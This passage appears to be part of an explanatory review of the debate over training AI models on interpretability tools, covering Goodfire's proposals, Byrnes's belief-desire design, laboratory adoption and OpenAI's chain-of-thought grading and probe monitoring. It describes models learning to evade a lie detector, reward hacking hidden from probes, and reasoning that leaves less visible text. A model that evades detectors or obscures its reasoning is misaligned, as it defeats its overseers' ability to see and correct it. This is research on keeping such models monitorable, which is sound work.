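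Participants in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, disagreed about whether this avoids the usual problem. One suggested that choosing parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts. Another replied that it would help only if developers knew and correctly interpreted every part, since the pressure would otherwise move to the parts they don't understand. This objection clearly applies to deleting directions, but it has less force against a method that removes the incentive to learn pirate speech. Developers could test such a method by checking, without using any of the labelled features, whether the trained model still talks like a pirate.

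Goodfire acknowledges that its plans conflict with using interpretability as a test set. It proposes training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and reserving more compute-intensive ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for an examination before release. But Goodfire points out that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information. If a network stopped fitting that assumption, the training and testing tools could fail together. Goodfire hopes that more flexible tools will avoid this, but calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

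### Separating beliefs from desires

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts the case against straightforward training of language models on interpretability, but defends research on a different kind of system, inspired by human compassion. People can feel distress because they believe a friend they can't see is suffering. Byrnes takes this to mean that the brain's reward system responds to something inside its learned model of the world.

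He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, $b(p)$ represents the system's beliefs about a plan $p$, and its desire for the plan is

$$D(p)=w\cdot b(p)$$

An interpretability tool reads the beliefs $b(p)$ and affects the reward, but the reward updates only $w$. No gradient from the tool changes the beliefs, so training has no direct way to make them harder to interpret.

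A few days later, Byrnes added a correction. If the system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the detector, changing $w$ can make it choose the undetected plan more often. His design removes the direct pressure on the activations, but it can still reinforce evasion that the system happens to try. The models that Cundy and Gleave trained with a lie detector learned to evade it in this way.

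A language model also has no known division between weights for beliefs and weights for desires. A comment on Byrnes's post suggests creating one with gradient routing, though this might reduce performance. Byrnes himself says his approach may not work, and argues only that it deserves more study.

### Would laboratories check?

Someone could agree with Nanda about every experiment and still oppose the research because they expect laboratories to adopt a useful technique before knowing it is safe. One critic argued that laboratories tend to assume a method doesn't cause obfuscation until someone shows that it does. If training on a probe appeared to eliminate reward hacking, laboratories might use it without a trusted detector that could reveal whether the reward hacking was only hidden.

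Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for obfuscation, but he would also want evidence that the damaged tools had been useful. He expected adoption to be slow because training systems are hard to change. Others replied that adding a probe's reading to a reward would take only days of work, and Nanda conceded that this version would be much easier. Developers may therefore have less time to settle the empirical questions than he first suggested.

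*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. Developers could train on interpretability if they evaluated the version of the model from before this training, made that version equally available, and did no capabilities training afterwards. If capabilities training resumed, each round could create new bad behaviours, and each round of training with interpretability tools would leave the behaviours the tools miss. The compromise would preserve the evidence about the earlier version, but developers would still need an independent test to learn whether the final step had improved anything.

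According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work during reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts that the wider proposal is enough but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI implemented all of it.

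Keeping interpretability out of training is hard in practice. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought in some of its training. OpenAI's evidence made it less concerned about these incidents, but it still aims to avoid the practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The episode supports both sides of the dispute, since OpenAI investigated and published the results, but only after the training had happened.

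OpenAI has also released tests of monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company runs such tests during training and before deployment. They are useful only while models put enough of their reasoning into text. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers are concerned that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into text. If that trend continued, monitors would depend more on activations.

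No laboratory appears to have published an equivalent rule for activations. OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and the system alerts people when they may need to intervene. Using probes for monitoring doesn't establish whether any of their readings also enter a reward. Even if none do, developers who change a training run after an alert apply some of the indirect pressure that Zvi described.

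Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, in November 2026. Goodfire, which advocates training with interpretability tools, will also use them to check OpenAI's models. Its researchers will analyse model internals and monitor training runs.
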